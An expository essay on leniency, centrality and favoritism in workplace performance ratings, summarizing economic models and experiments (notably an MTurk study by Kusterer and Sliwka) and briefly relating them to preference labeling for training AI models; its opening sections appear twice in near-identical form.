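# Leniency, centrality and favoritism in subjective performance evaluation, and their counterparts in preference labeling

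## What makes a subjective performance evaluation biased?

A subjective performance evaluation is a rating of someone's work that depends on an evaluator's judgment and that nobody can check against an agreed measure. A familiar example is the annual appraisal, in which a manager scores each team member from one to five. Psychologists, economists and accounting researchers have studied such ratings for decades and keep finding that they are too high (leniency), too close together (centrality, or compression), and skewed toward people the evaluator likes (favoritism). AI companies now depend on a related kind of judgment, because they train their models partly on people's opinions of the models' answers.

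### The firm, the supervisor and the subordinate

An appraisal involves three parties. The firm needs to know who works well so that it can decide bonuses and promotions. The subordinate does the work and gains or loses by the rating. The supervisor sees at least part of the work and reports on it to the firm. Supervisors are usually employees themselves, so they don't pay for generous ratings with their own money, and their interests may differ from the firm's.

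Some jobs hardly need a supervisor's opinion because output can be counted. Economists have measured it in windshields replaced, trees planted and fruit picked. *Subjective Performance Evaluations and Employee Careers*, by Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel, describes where counting works poorly: people do many different tasks in changing conditions, they work in teams, or their actions affect the firm's value over both the short and the long run. Counting can also backfire, because people then work toward the count. *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) makes this point about objective measures used alone. It also cites a 1991 estimate that more than 70% of firms had a formal appraisal system.

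Measuring performance requires some judgment, even in jobs with countable output. *Pay for Performance* (National Research Council, 1991) calls the contrast between objective and subjective measures a false one, since somebody must first decide which parts of a job matter. In its example, the armed forces and a car dealership would value identical repairs by an auto mechanic differently, because the armed forces also care about "military bearing". "True performance" therefore means performance at whatever the firm wants from the job, which assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the firm knows what it wants.

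### Leniency, centrality and favoritism

A subordinate's true performance is *a*, on a scale from 0 to 100. The supervisor sees only a performance signal, *s* = *a* + *e*, where *e* is random error from things like a lucky month, a difficult client, or which meeting the supervisor happened to attend. A careful judge would form the best estimate of *a* by combining *s* with general knowledge of how people in that job perform. The supervisor's rating, *r*, is biased when it departs from that estimate.

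- Leniency means that ratings exceed the best estimates on average across the people rated. Severity is the opposite.
- Centrality means that ratings differ less from person to person than the best estimates do. If the evidence puts one subordinate ten points above another and the ratings put them four points apart, the supervisor has compressed the difference. The bunch can sit anywhere on the scale, including the top.
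- Favoritism means that the supervisor rates one of two equally good performers higher because of a personal preference. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, treat it as a cost that firms must weigh against supervisors' demands for authority. It can occur without any leniency, if the supervisor underrates the others by as much as the favorites gain.

Halo is a separate fault that occurs only when a supervisor scores several aspects of one person's work. A single impression affects every score, so a subordinate known for punctuality also gets high marks for accuracy and teamwork. Research reviewed by the National Research Council committee suggests this may happen because supervisors turn the behavior they observe into judgments about general traits, such as maturity or perseverance, and remember the traits. The answers to ten questions about specific behavior may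 then all reflect the same general opinion.

A supervisor's ratings can also be noisy. Haste and poor memory make some ratings too high and others too low, with errors that average out. Noise makes ratings less useful, but it calls for different remedies from bias. For example, averaging over several raters reduces noise but does not correct a leniency they all share.

### Correct bunching and deserved praise

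A supervisor who bunches ratings may be doing the job properly. An outstanding signal usually owes something to luck, and so does a dreadful one, so a careful judge pulls both toward the average. If *m* is average performance in the group, and if true performance and error both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, then

best estimate = *m* + *w* × (*s* − *m*)

where *w* is the variance of true performance divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. The noisier the signal, the smaller *w* becomes and the more the judge should discount.

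Golman and Bhatia give an example in which average performance is 50 and the standard deviation is 8 for true performance and 6 for the error, so *w* is 64/(64 + 36), or 0.64. A worker whose signal is 60 should get an estimate of 56.4, and a worker whose signal is 40 should get 43.6. The 20-point gap between their signals shrinks to 12.8 points between their estimates.

Comparing the spread of ratings with the spread of true performance can therefore suggest centrality bias even when the judge has made no error. In the example, a faultless judge's ratings have a standard deviation of 6.4, against 8 for true performance. Golman and Bhatia call that shortfall centrality bias because they compare ratings with true competence. Given the evidence the supervisor had, however, the narrower spread is not an error, and the way to reduce the shortfall is to supply more evidence. With four independent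 signals instead of one, *w* rises to 0.88 and the standard deviation of the careful judge's ratings rises to about 7.5. Explaining why supervisors might bunch ratings more than their evidence warrants, or inflate them, requires looking at their motives.

A high average rating is also weak evidence of bias, because the staff may be good. Firms choose whom they hire and sometimes dismiss those who do badly. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017), in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, studied a Scandinavian service firm known as an attractive employer, where earnings averaged 185% of the national mean. Employees there may deserve ratings above the middle of the scale.

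The middle of a scale does not mark the average worker, because nothing fixes what a 4 means. In the six companies that Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel compared, ratings rose with experience in some, fell in others, and rose and then fell in still others. They thought it implausible that productivity varied with experience in such different ways, so they prefer to interpret ratings as rankings within narrow groups of peers with similar experience, education and background. I find no better way to compare ratings across firms, but it cannot measure leniency, because a ranking cannot be too high on average.

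## What makes a subjective performance evaluation biased?

A subjective performance evaluation is a rating of someone's work that rests on an evaluator's judgment and that nobody can check against an agreed measure. A familiar example is the annual appraisal, in which a manager scores each team member from one to five. Over decades of research, psychologists, economists and accounting researchers have repeatedly found the same distortions in such ratings. The ratings are too high (leniency), they bunch together (centrality, or compression), and they favor people whom the evaluator likes (favoritism). Companies that develop AI models now depend on related judgments, because they train the models partly on people's opinions of the models' answers.

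### The firm, the supervisor and the subordinate

An appraisal involves three parties. The firm needs to know who works well so that it can set bonuses and decide promotions. The subordinate does the work and gains or loses by the rating. The supervisor sees at least part of the work and reports on it to the firm. Supervisors are usually employees themselves, so they do not pay for generous ratings with their own money, and their interests may differ from the firm's.

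Some jobs hardly need the supervisor's opinion because their output can be counted. Economists have measured windshields replaced, trees planted and fruit picked. Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel, in *Subjective Performance Evaluations and Employee Careers*, write that counting fails when people do many different tasks in changing conditions, work in teams, or affect the firm's value over both the short and the long run. Even where output can be counted, relying on objective measures alone can backfire because people work to raise the count, as Golman and Bhatia (2012) point out in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*. They also cite a 1991 estimate that more than 70% of firms had a formal appraisal system.

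Evaluating performance requires some judgment, even in jobs with countable output. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) calls the contrast between objective and subjective measures a false one, since somebody must first decide which parts of a job matter. In its example, the armed forces and a car dealership would value an auto mechanic's identical repairs differently, because the armed forces also care about "military bearing". "True performance" therefore means performance at whatever the firm wants from the job, which assumes that the firm knows what it wants.

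### Leniency, centrality and favoritism

A subordinate has a true performance, *a*, on a scale from 0 to 100. The supervisor can't observe *a* directly and sees only a performance signal, *s* = *a* + *e*, where *e* is random error from things like a lucky month, a difficult client, or which meeting the supervisor happened to attend. The supervisor then gives a rating, *r*. A careful supervisor would combine the signal with general knowledge of how people in that job perform to reach a best estimate of *a*. The rating is biased if it departs from that estimate.

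- Leniency means that ratings exceed the best estimates on average across the group. Severity is the opposite.
- Centrality means that ratings differ less from person to person than the best estimates do. If the evidence puts one subordinate ten points above another and the ratings put them four points apart, the supervisor has compressed the difference. The bunch can sit anywhere on the scale, including the top.
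- Favoritism means that the supervisor rates one of two equally good performers higher because of a personal preference. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, treat it as a cost that firms must weigh against supervisors' demands for authority. It can occur without any leniency, if the supervisor underrates the others by as much as the favorites gain.

Halo is a separate fault that occurs only when a supervisor scores several aspects of one person's work. A single impression affects every score, so a subordinate known for punctuality also gets high marks for accuracy and teamwork. Research reviewed by the National Research Council committee suggests this may happen because supervisors seem to turn the behavior they observe into judgments about general traits, such as maturity or perseverance, and remember the traits. Their answers to ten questions about specific behavior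 may then all reflect the same opinion.

Haste and poor memory can also make a supervisor's ratings noisy, meaning that some are too high and others too low, but the errors cancel out on average. Averaging over several raters reduces this noise but not leniency that all the raters share.

### Correct bunching and deserved praise

A supervisor who bunches ratings may be doing the job properly. An outstanding signal usually owes something to luck, and so does a dreadful one, so a careful judge pulls both toward the average. If *m* is average performance in the group, and if true performance and error both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, then

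best estimate = *m* + *w* × (*s* − *m*)

where *w* is the variance of true performance divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. The noisier the signal, the smaller *w* becomes and the more the judge should discount.

Golman and Bhatia give an example in which average performance is 50, the standard deviation of true performance is 8, and the standard deviation of the error is 6, so *w* is 64/(64 + 36), or 0.64. A worker whose signal is 60 should get an estimate of 56.4, and a worker whose signal is 40 should get 43.6. The estimates are therefore only 12.8 points apart, although the signals differ by 20.

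This makes comparing spreads a problematic way to detect centrality. In the example, a faultless judge's ratings have a standard deviation of 6.4, against 8 for true performance. Golman and Bhatia call that shortfall centrality bias because they compare ratings with true competence. But the supervisor made no error given the evidence available, and the way to reduce the shortfall is to supply more evidence. With four independent signals instead of one, *w* rises to 0.88 and the standard deviation of the faultless judge's ratings rises to about 7.5.

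A high average rating is also weak evidence of bias, since the staff may be good. Firms choose whom they hire and sometimes dismiss those who do badly. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017), in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, studied a Scandinavian service firm known as an attractive employer, where earnings averaged 185% of the national mean. If employees there score above the middle of the scale, their ratings may be accurate.

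The middle of a rating scale does not mark the average worker, because there is no fixed standard for what a 4 means. Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel compared six companies and found that ratings rose with experience in some, fell in others, and rose then fell in others. They thought it implausible that productivity followed such different patterns, and they prefer to interpret ratings as rankings within narrow groups of people with similar experience, education and background. That is probably the safest way to compare ratings across firms, but it cannot measure leniency, because rankings cannot be too high on average.

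### Rating error and informativeness

How much a bias matters depends on whether the firm can correct for it. In *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Kusterer and Sliwka (2023) distinguish two measures of rating quality. Rating error is the average squared gap between the rating and true performance, and it matters to anyone who takes ratings at face value. Informativeness is how well someone who knows the usual biases can predict true performance from the ratings. Kusterer and Sliwka measure it mainly by R², the share of the variation in true performance that the ratings account for.

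The careful judge in the example above gives ratings with an R² of 0.64. If every supervisor in the firm adds exactly ten points, rating error rises from 23 to 123, but R² stays at 0.64 because the firm can subtract the ten points. Suppose instead that half of the supervisors add nothing and half add twenty, and the firm cannot tell which are which. Average inflation is still ten, but subtracting ten leaves some people ten points too high and others ten points too low, and R² falls to about 0.19. If the firm learned who the generous supervisors were, it could correct each supervisor's ratings separately and bring R² back to 0.64.

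Subtraction can't always undo leniency, though, because real scales have ends. If a supervisor adds one point on a five-point scale, fours and fives both become fives, and no later correction can separate them. Compression causes a similar loss when supervisors have to round to whole categories.

Kusterer and Sliwka tested the distinction on Amazon's MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had 780 people type text from hard-to-read images, ten pages of ten images each, and defined performance as the percentage typed correctly. They then randomly matched each worker with another participant, who acted as supervisor. In the basic version, the supervisor saw the result of one page and rated performance on all ten. When the rating had no consequences, supervisors showed no significant leniency, with an average rating of 43.2 and average performance of 42.6. In another group, the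 worker earned a bonus of up to two dollars that rose with the rating. The average rating in that group was 51.5, against performance of 42.8, and R² dropped from 0.180 to 0.075. Adding the same nine points to every rating would not by itself have changed R², so the drop more likely came from inflation that varied between supervisors.

The same experiment also shows that the spread of ratings can be misleading, because noise can completely hide compression. Supervisors with no bonus to hand out raised their ratings by only about 0.6 points for each extra point in the signal, close to what a careful judge would do. Yet their ratings had a variance of 638, compared with 243 for true performance, because individual supervisors were so erratic.

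### How researchers detect bias

Firms use subjective ratings because they cannot fully observe true performance, so researchers outside the laboratory have to measure bias indirectly. The most direct check compares ratings with some objective measure of the same work. In the Scandinavian firm, Frederiksen and colleagues had rankings of branches on financial results and customer satisfaction and, for some employees, the growth of their clients' portfolios. Such measures usually cover only part of a job, so a high rating for someone with mediocre sales may reflect either leniency or good work that sales figures miss.

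Another approach compares the ratings that different raters give the same people. Raters often disagree, which Adler, Campion and colleagues list among the complaints against ratings in their debate over whether companies should abolish them. In the Scandinavian firm, the average employee had 3.3 supervisors between 2004 and 2014, so Frederiksen and colleagues could separate each worker's effect on ratings from each supervisor's. They counted a 4 or 5 out of 5 as a pass, and 46% of ratings were passes. Moving from a supervisor at the 10th percentile of generosity to one at the 90th raised a worker's chance of a pass by 37 percentage points. They found little sign that good workers tended to have generous supervisors.

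That is a large effect, but not all of it is necessarily bias, since high raters may also be better managers whose teams perform better. The method measures only differences between supervisors, so it can't detect inflation if all of them inflate by the same amount.

The MTurk experiment assigned raters at random, so generous supervisors were not systematically matched with better workers. The experimenters also knew each worker's true performance exactly, which let them measure leniency itself. The setting was less realistic, however, because supervisors and workers were strangers who never met. As Kusterer and Sliwka point out, favoritism toward a particular person could not arise.

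### How companies' ratings are distributed

Golman and Bhatia cite Bretz, Milkovich and Read, who reported in 1992 that US companies typically put 60 to 70% of staff in the top two of five categories. They also cite Murphy's 1992 study of the US drug company Merck, which rated employees on a thirteen-category scale in the 1980s. Over 70% of employees were in three of those categories, and the vast majority were in the top five.

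Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel later combined personnel records from six companies. One company used only six levels of its 18-level scale for 93% of its ratings. The table shows the other five, with Fokker, a Dutch aircraft maker, split into two groups of staff.

| Company | Years | Categories | In the bottom two | In the most common one | In the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US service firm, managers | 1969–1988 | 5 | 1% | 50% | 82% |
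| Fokker, blue-collar | 1987–1996 | 6 | 1% | 44% | 14% |
| Fokker, white-collar | 1987–1996 | 5 | 4% | 81% | 14% |
| Italian bank, non-managers | 1990–1995 | 5 | 3% | 45% | 83% |
| European drug company | 2007–2011 | 5 | 3% | 51% | 47% |
| European service firm | 2004–2009 | 5 | 3% | 47% | 55% |

The share in the top two categories ranges from 14% to 83%, so the figure of 60 to 70% does not hold for every company. All the companies rarely use the bottom of the scale. Fokker's white-collar staff are the clearest case of ratings bunching without a high average, since four in five received the middle grade. At the Italian bank, 45% were in the top category, where the rating can't distinguish good employees from excellent ones. The Scandinavian firm is probably the European service firm in the last row, followed for longer. Its ratings show much the same pattern up to 2014. Of 85,269 ratings,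 91% were a 3 or a 4, and about 3% were lower.

For the reasons above, none of these distributions proves bias by itself. Scores also vary more at some firms. *What Do Performance Appraisals Do?* (Cappelli and Conyon, 2016) examined one US company between 2001 and 2007 and found that scores differed considerably between employees, and for the same employee over time.

*Relationships Between Performance Evaluation Elements* (Merchant, Stringer and Shantapriyan, 2023) analyzed two years of records on over 700 managers and professionals in a large service conglomerate, which intended to give an objective and a subjective rating equal weight in bonuses. The company rigorously enforced a cap on the average subjective rating, and apparently because of this, the subjective ratings showed no leniency. They also showed no centrality, since they varied more from person to person than the objective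 ratings did. The two kinds of rating correlated only weakly, so there did not seem to be a halo effect, in which good objective results raise a supervisor's subjective rating.

Leniency did appear in the objective half of this company's evaluations, and it was particularly high during a time of economic stress. People presumably have some say in what counts as meeting an objective target, and the cap did not apply to that decision. The case covers a single firm without a comparison group, so it cannot establish the cap's effect. But it is evidence against the assumption that subjective ratings are always the lenient ones, and a reason for researchers to be careful when using an objective score as the benchmark. A cap on the average would not prevent favoritism anyway, since a supervisor can rate favorites higher and stay under the cap by rating others lower.

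### Judging the answers of AI models

Developers of AI models face a version of the firm's problem, because no count measures whether an answer is helpful or well written. They therefore employ labelers, who read a request and two possible answers from a model and choose the better one. These choices, sometimes combined with users' own verdicts, are called preference data. The developer uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how much people will like it. The developer then adjusts the original model over many rounds so that it produces answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Through the reward model, a labeler's verdict also affects how the AI model answers other people's requests.

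## Why would a supervisor who values accuracy inflate and compress ratings?

Supervisors who value accuracy may still inflate ratings if they also care about something else. In Prendergast and Topel's model, the supervisor cares about the subordinate's pay and gives up some accuracy to raise it. In Golman and Bhatia's model, the supervisor minds underrating people more than overrating them, and so rates higher whenever the evidence is inconclusive. The models differ on whether better evidence would reduce inflation, and Kusterer and Sliwka's MTurk experiment provides a test.

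### Trading accuracy for a subordinate's pay

Suppose each point of the rating adds *t* dollars to the subordinate's pay, and the supervisor values an extra dollar for the subordinate as much as *η* dollars of their own money. Adding a point is then worth *ηt* dollars to the supervisor. In Prendergast and Topel's model, *η* is positive if the supervisor likes the subordinate, negative if the supervisor dislikes them, and zero if the supervisor is indifferent.

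Unchecked, supervisors would give everyone they like the highest possible rating. In the model, the firm restrains them by comparing each rating, *r*, with management's own noisy observation of the same work, *f*, which might be an output figure or an executive's impression. It fines the supervisor ½*p*(*r* − *f*)², where *p* is the price of bias, so doubling the gap between *r* and *f* quadruples the fine.

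The supervisor has to choose *r* without knowing *f*, so the natural starting point is a best guess of *f*. The supervisor then adds a bias of *b* points, which costs ½*pb*² on average. (Random error in *f* leads to further fines, but the supervisor can't do anything about those.) Each extra point of bias brings the same benefit, *ηt*, while its cost rises at the rate *pb*. The supervisor stops when the two are equal:

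*b* = *ηt* / *p*

Suppose each rating point brings the subordinate $100, the supervisor values the subordinate's dollar at 10 cents, and *p* is $2. The first point of inflation is worth $10 to the supervisor and adds $1 to expected fines. The fifth is also worth $10 but adds $9. A sixth would add $11, so the supervisor stops at five. A supervisor who dislikes a subordinate to the same degree gives a rating five points too low.

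Even a supervisor who cares a lot about accuracy inflates ratings a little, because the first points of inflation always carry very little penalty. In Kusterer and Sliwka's version of the model, *p* includes the supervisor's own dislike of being wrong as well as any fine, and *t* includes the subordinate's pleasure in a good rating. A stronger dislike of error reduces inflation but never eliminates it as long as the supervisor cares at all about the subordinate's gain.

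The bias grows in proportion to the bonus the firm pays for each rating point. Prendergast and Topel cite a 1987 study of Navy supervisors who distorted their evaluations to get the outcomes they wanted. The firm can reduce the bias by raising *p*, but supervisors value their power over subordinates' pay, which complicates how firms design pay.

The bias doesn't depend on performance, so a favorite gets the same five points after a good year as after a bad one. The original model also doesn't produce leniency, because Prendergast and Topel assume that likes and dislikes average out to zero. They assume this for convenience, since a firm that knew the average bias could correct for it. Kusterer and Sliwka instead assume that supervisors have some goodwill toward subordinates in general, as most people do toward strangers in economic experiments. The same formula then produces ratings that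 are too high on average.

### How a check on the supervisor compresses ratings

The check also affects the supervisor's starting point. Management's separate observation is unlikely to include whatever luck affected the supervisor's signal. The best guess of what management saw is therefore the careful judge's estimate from the previous section, *m* + *w*(*s* − *m*). The full reporting rule is

*r* = *m* + *w*(*s* − *m*) + *ηt* / *p*

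So supervisors understate good performances and overstate bad ones, compared with what they saw. In the extreme case where everyone in the job is equally able, *w* is zero and the supervisor reports the expected performance for everybody. Prendergast and Topel point out that this compression happens whenever someone checks a report against another person's observation, even if the supervisor has no favorites.

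This isn't centrality if management compares the rating with a raw, unbiased observation. The best guess of that observation is also the best estimate of true performance, so the supervisor discounts the signal only as much as the evidence warrants. But management may instead check the rating against its own opinion of the employee, and careful managers will already have discounted what they saw. A supervisor trying to match that opinion discounts twice, and the second discount is centrality caused by the check. In the example from the previous section, where *m* is 50 and *w* is 0.64, a signal of 60 supports an estimate of 56.4. If management discounts by the same factor, the supervisor's best guess of its opinion is only 54.1.

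Compression also makes favoritism worse if the firm tries to maintain incentives. When *w* is 0.64, an extra point of performance raises the rating by only 0.64 points. To pay subordinates $100 for each point of actual performance, the firm must pay about $156 for each rating point. In the example above, this would increase the favorite's advantage from 5 points to 7.8.

### When the evaluator pays the bonus

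Supervisors in this model give generous ratings at the firm's expense. An owner who both rates an employee and pays the bonus has the opposite incentive, because every rating point costs the owner money. *Costs and benefits of discretion in performance evaluation and patterns of bias* (Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger, 2025) analyzes this case mathematically and finds that the owner rates too low on average. An owner who can commit to a reporting procedure in advance instead chooses a lenient one, because employees enjoy being overrated and will accept lower pay in return.

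Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger also find what they call a centrality bias in both cases, because the ratings vary less than the owner's observations. But in their model the owner correctly anticipates how hard the employee works, so all the variation in those observations is noise. A careful judge would ignore it and give the same rating every time, so by that standard the ratings vary too much.

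### A safety margin against underrating

Golman and Bhatia consider a supervisor who would give accurate ratings if the evidence were perfect. When it isn't, the supervisor risks rating someone too high or too low, and being unfairly harsh feels worse than being unfairly kind. Sympathy could explain this, as could a wish to avoid discouraging someone or causing conflict.

The supervisor in their example considers each point of underrating six times as bad as a point of overrating. If a rating is already too high, raising it by one more point adds one unit of regret. If it is still too low, the extra point removes six units. The supervisor therefore raises the rating until it is six times as likely to be too high as too low, which is a six in seven (86%) chance of being too generous.

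This safety margin grows with the supervisor's uncertainty. With the numbers from the previous section, a careful supervisor's uncertainty about a worker after seeing one signal has a standard deviation of 4.8 points. To be 86% sure of not underrating the worker, the supervisor has to add about 1.07 standard deviations, or 5.1 points, to the estimate.

| Signal | Best estimate | Rating with the safety margin |
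|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| 40 | 43.6 | 48.7 |

The stronger worker's rating is slightly above the signal, although the supervisor knows luck probably raised the signal. The weaker worker's rating is almost nine points above the signal. The average rating across the staff is 55.1, and about 79% of workers get a rating above the true average of 50.

If the supervisor saw four independent signals for each worker instead of one, the margin would fall from 5.1 points to 3.0, and ratings would follow the evidence more closely. Weak performers' ratings would fall the most. A worker whose signals averaged 40 would be rated 44.2 instead of 48.7, while one whose signals averaged 60 would be rated 61.8, almost the same as before.

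In Prendergast and Topel's model, by contrast, more evidence doesn't change average inflation, because *ηt*/*p* does not depend on how much the supervisor knows. Kusterer and Sliwka attribute the difference mainly to Golman and Bhatia's assumption that underrating feels worse than overrating. But Golman and Bhatia show that this asymmetry can itself come from caring about the subordinate's pay. Suppose the supervisor loses one unit for each point of error in either direction, but values the subordinate's gain from each rating point at 5/7 of a unit. The supervisor then loses a net 2/7 of a unit by overrating by a point and 12/7 by underrating by a point, six times as much. If pay doesn't depend on the rating, the asymmetry and the inflation both disappear.

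The more basic difference is how a supervisor's dislike of an error grows with its size. If it grows with the square of the error, small errors barely matter, so a supervisor who knows a worker's exact performance will still add a few points. If it grows in proportion to the error, the dislike of even the first point of inflation outweighs the benefit, so a supervisor who is certain of the worker's performance reports it truthfully. It is hard to say in advance which assumption describes real supervisors better.

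Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports the safety margin explanation. Golman and Bhatia cite a 2011 field study by Bol, which found more bias where managers had close relationships with employees and information was hard to gather. They also cite studies that found financial analysts' forecasts are more optimistic when a company's earnings are harder to predict. But analysts have other reasons for optimism, and Golman and Bhatia doubt that fairness is the main one.

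### What happened when ratings set pay

Kusterer and Sliwka divided their 780 pairs of workers and supervisors into six equal groups. In some groups, the worker earned a bonus of two cents per rating point. In some, the supervisor lost money for rating inaccurately. The loss rose with the square of the error, as in Prendergast and Topel's model: 4 cents for an error of 10 points, 16 cents for 20, and a dollar for 50, out of a four-dollar payment. Most supervisors saw the result of one of the worker's ten pages, and the rest saw four. A single page was an unreliable guide, partly because the pages had different time limits. All supervisors saw how the whole group of workers had performed, so they knew what was average.

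| Worker's bonus depends on rating | Supervisor paid for accuracy | Pages seen | Average performance | Average rating | Variance of ratings | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 42.6 | 43.2 | 638 | 0.180 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 427 | 0.120 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 42.8 | 51.5 | 633 | 0.075 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 42.4 | 46.7 | 551 | 0.134 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 42.7 | 50.4 | 562 | 0.168 |
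| Yes | Yes | 4 | 42.3 | 45.6 | 445 | 0.264 |

The bonus raised the average rating, which had been nearly accurate, by 8.3 points. Supervisors became more lenient at every level of performance, but how much ratings rose with the signal did not noticeably change, so ratings were about as compressed as before. The reporting rule implies this pattern because the bias is a fixed amount added to each rating.

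Supervisors in the third row of the table would never meet the workers they rated, and the researchers paid the bonus. They could have given every worker 100 without losing any money. Yet their average rating was only 51.5, so most of them must have cared about accuracy for its own sake.

Paying supervisors for accuracy removed about two thirds of the inflation caused by the bonus. Without a bonus, there was no inflation to remove, and paying for accuracy didn't change the average rating. The size of the reduction is uncertain, but its direction fits the model. The penalties were small. A ten-point error cost the supervisor 4 cents, while ten extra points gave the worker 20 cents.

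The formula gives a rough estimate of how much supervisors valued the worker's pay and accurate ratings. Among supervisors who saw one page, after adjusting for what they saw, the bonus raised ratings by 9.6 points without accuracy pay and 3.0 points with it. Both figures fit a supervisor who values a dollar for the worker about as much as 17 cents for themselves, and dislikes a 20-point error about as much as losing 7 cents. These estimates are only illustrative, because the 3.0-point increase could be due to chance.

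### Does more evidence reduce inflation?

Supervisors who saw four pages differentiated more between workers than those who saw one. In the groups with a bonus, an extra point in the signal raised the rating by about 0.7 points when supervisors saw four pages and by about 0.5 when they saw one. In a laboratory experiment on group evaluations by Ockenfels and Sliwka, ratings were also less compressed when several signals were available, whether one supervisor saw them all or a group of supervisors saw one each. Both models imply this result, because supervisors should give more weight to better evidence.

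However, average inflation hardly changed. Ratings were about 1.2 points lower with four pages than with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kusterer and Sliwka conclude there is no evidence for the effect Golman and Bhatia predicted.

That is correct, but the experiment was probably too small to rule the effect out. If the proper weight on a single page is about 0.6, four pages leave about 40% less uncertainty than one, so the safety margin should also shrink by about 40%. Inflation averaged about 6.5 points in the two groups that had a bonus and saw one page, so the expected fall is about 2.6 points. The measured fall was 1.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6, so the result is consistent with both the expected fall and no fall at all.

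The task may also have been poorly suited to detecting a safety margin. Supervisors were unsure how many images a stranger had typed correctly, and they had little reason to feel guilty about guessing slightly low. A manager is often unsure whether poor results were the employee's fault, and blaming someone unfairly is more serious than underestimating a count. Kusterer and Sliwka cite two experiments on online market ratings in which people gave more lenient feedback when they could not tell why a seller had delivered poor quality.

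### Kinder supervisors were more careful

The reporting rule implies that supervisors who care more about others should inflate ratings more, especially when pay is at stake. To test this, the researchers had each supervisor make a series of choices about dividing money with a worker they had not rated. They considered supervisors who gave up more to benefit the worker to be more prosocial.

When neither the worker's bonus nor the supervisor's own pay depended on the rating, more prosocial supervisors gave higher ratings, by 5.6 points for each standard deviation of the prosociality measure. The formula predicts a larger difference when a bonus is at stake, but the difference fell to about 2 points, which could be due to chance. Less prosocial supervisors had also become generous, perhaps because the researchers paid for the bonuses. So the formula predicts the effects of *t* and *p* well,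 but this measure of *η* does not predict who will inflate ratings.

Prosocial supervisors also took more care. For each standard deviation higher on the prosociality measure, supervisors spent about 13 seconds longer on a task that typically took a minute and a half, and they wrote longer explanations of their ratings. Their ratings were also more accurate. The average squared error was lower by 65, compared with about 540 in the group with no bonus and no accuracy pay. Kusterer and Sliwka had expected the opposite and did not design the experiment to explain this result, so the link between prosociality and care is tentative.

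Golman and Bhatia's model seems to imply that firms should hire less altruistic managers, but they warn against that conclusion because altruistic people may also be more conscientious. The experiment supports their caution, but it measured kindness toward strangers, and a supervisor's affection for a particular subordinate could have quite different effects.

### Why the ratings varied more than performance

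Ratings varied more than true performance in all six groups. Even the lowest variance of ratings, 427, was well above the variance of performance.

Each supervisor rated only one worker, so the variance of the ratings includes all the differences between supervisors. Among supervisors who saw one page and were not paid for accuracy, the page result and whether there was a bonus together explain only 27% of the variation in ratings. Most of the rest comes from supervisors judging similar evidence differently.

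Ratings can vary widely across a company even when every supervisor compresses them. If one manager gives everybody 30 and another, with an equally large team, gives everybody 70, the variance of the firm's ratings is 400, although neither manager has distinguished between any two members of their team. This weakens one conclusion from the service conglomerate in the previous section, where subjective ratings varied more than objective ones. Its supervisors may have differentiated well within their teams, or some may have been more generous than others.

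A better measure is how much a rating changes when the evidence changes. *Determinants of Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Kusterer and Sliwka, 2026), the registry entry for the experiment, defines compression this way. If a careful judge would raise a rating by 0.6 points for each extra point in the signal, a supervisor who raises it by 0.3 is compressing, however noisy the ratings are. To use this measure, researchers need to know what the supervisor saw. They control that in an experiment, but company records rarely contain it. Without it, they can at least compare people who share a supervisor, which removes differences in generosity between supervisors.

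### How useful the ratings were

Taken at face value, the ratings were less accurate than assuming that every worker was average. That assumption would have given a mean squared error of about 242. The ratings had an error of about 540 in the group with no bonus and no accuracy pay, and about 360 even in the best group, where supervisors saw four pages and earned more for accuracy.

A firm that knew how to discount the ratings could still learn from them. Kusterer and Sliwka illustrate this with a hypothetical employer who can move workers to a more demanding job, where good performance is worth more and poor performance does more harm. The employer predicts each worker's performance from the rating and promotes those predicted to be better than average. By their formula, perfect knowledge of performance would add about 6.2 points of output per worker. Ratings that had no consequences would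 add about 2.6 points, while ratings that set the worker's bonus would add only 1.7. The best group's ratings would add 3.2.

Using one rating both to set pay and to decide whom to promote makes the rating less useful for promotion. Accuracy pay prevented this harm in the experiment. Among supervisors who received it, R² was 0.134 with the bonus and 0.120 without it. Showing supervisors more pages raised R² whether or not they received accuracy pay.

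With only 130 pairs in each group, some of these differences could be due to chance. Chance probably explains why accuracy pay seemed to lower R² from 0.180 to 0.120 when there was no bonus, although the ratings became less erratic. The evidence is firmer where ratings set the worker's bonus. There, paying supervisors for accuracy significantly reduced the squared error and raised the imaginary employer's profit.

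### Ratings for pay and ratings for research

Psychologists had suspected since at least 1951 that managers rate more generously when a rating affects someone's pay or promotion than when it serves only research or feedback. Later studies split roughly evenly on whether they do. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 experiments that varied the purpose of the rating, with a total sample of 57,775.

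Ratings for pay, promotion and similar decisions were on average 0.25 standard deviations higher than ratings for research, enough to move someone from the middle of the research ratings to about the 60th percentile. Jawahar and Williams report a main figure of 0.32, which adjusts the observed gap of 0.25 to estimate how large it would be if ratings contained no random error.

The effect was much larger where the consequences were real. These figures all include the adjustment:

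| Comparison | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Workplaces, 0.41 | Laboratories, 0.09 |
| Raters | Members of organizations, 0.50 | Students, 0.22 |
| Direction | Rating subordinates, 0.40 | Rating superiors, 0.09 |

Some of these averages rest on only six or eight studies, and the categories overlap, since laboratory raters are often students. The pattern still suggests that asking raters to imagine that their ratings affect someone's pay is a weak substitute for real pay. Kusterer and Sliwka's results fit this interpretation. Their supervisors rated strangers over the internet, but the bonuses were real, and the 8.3-point increase in ratings was about a third of a standard deviation.

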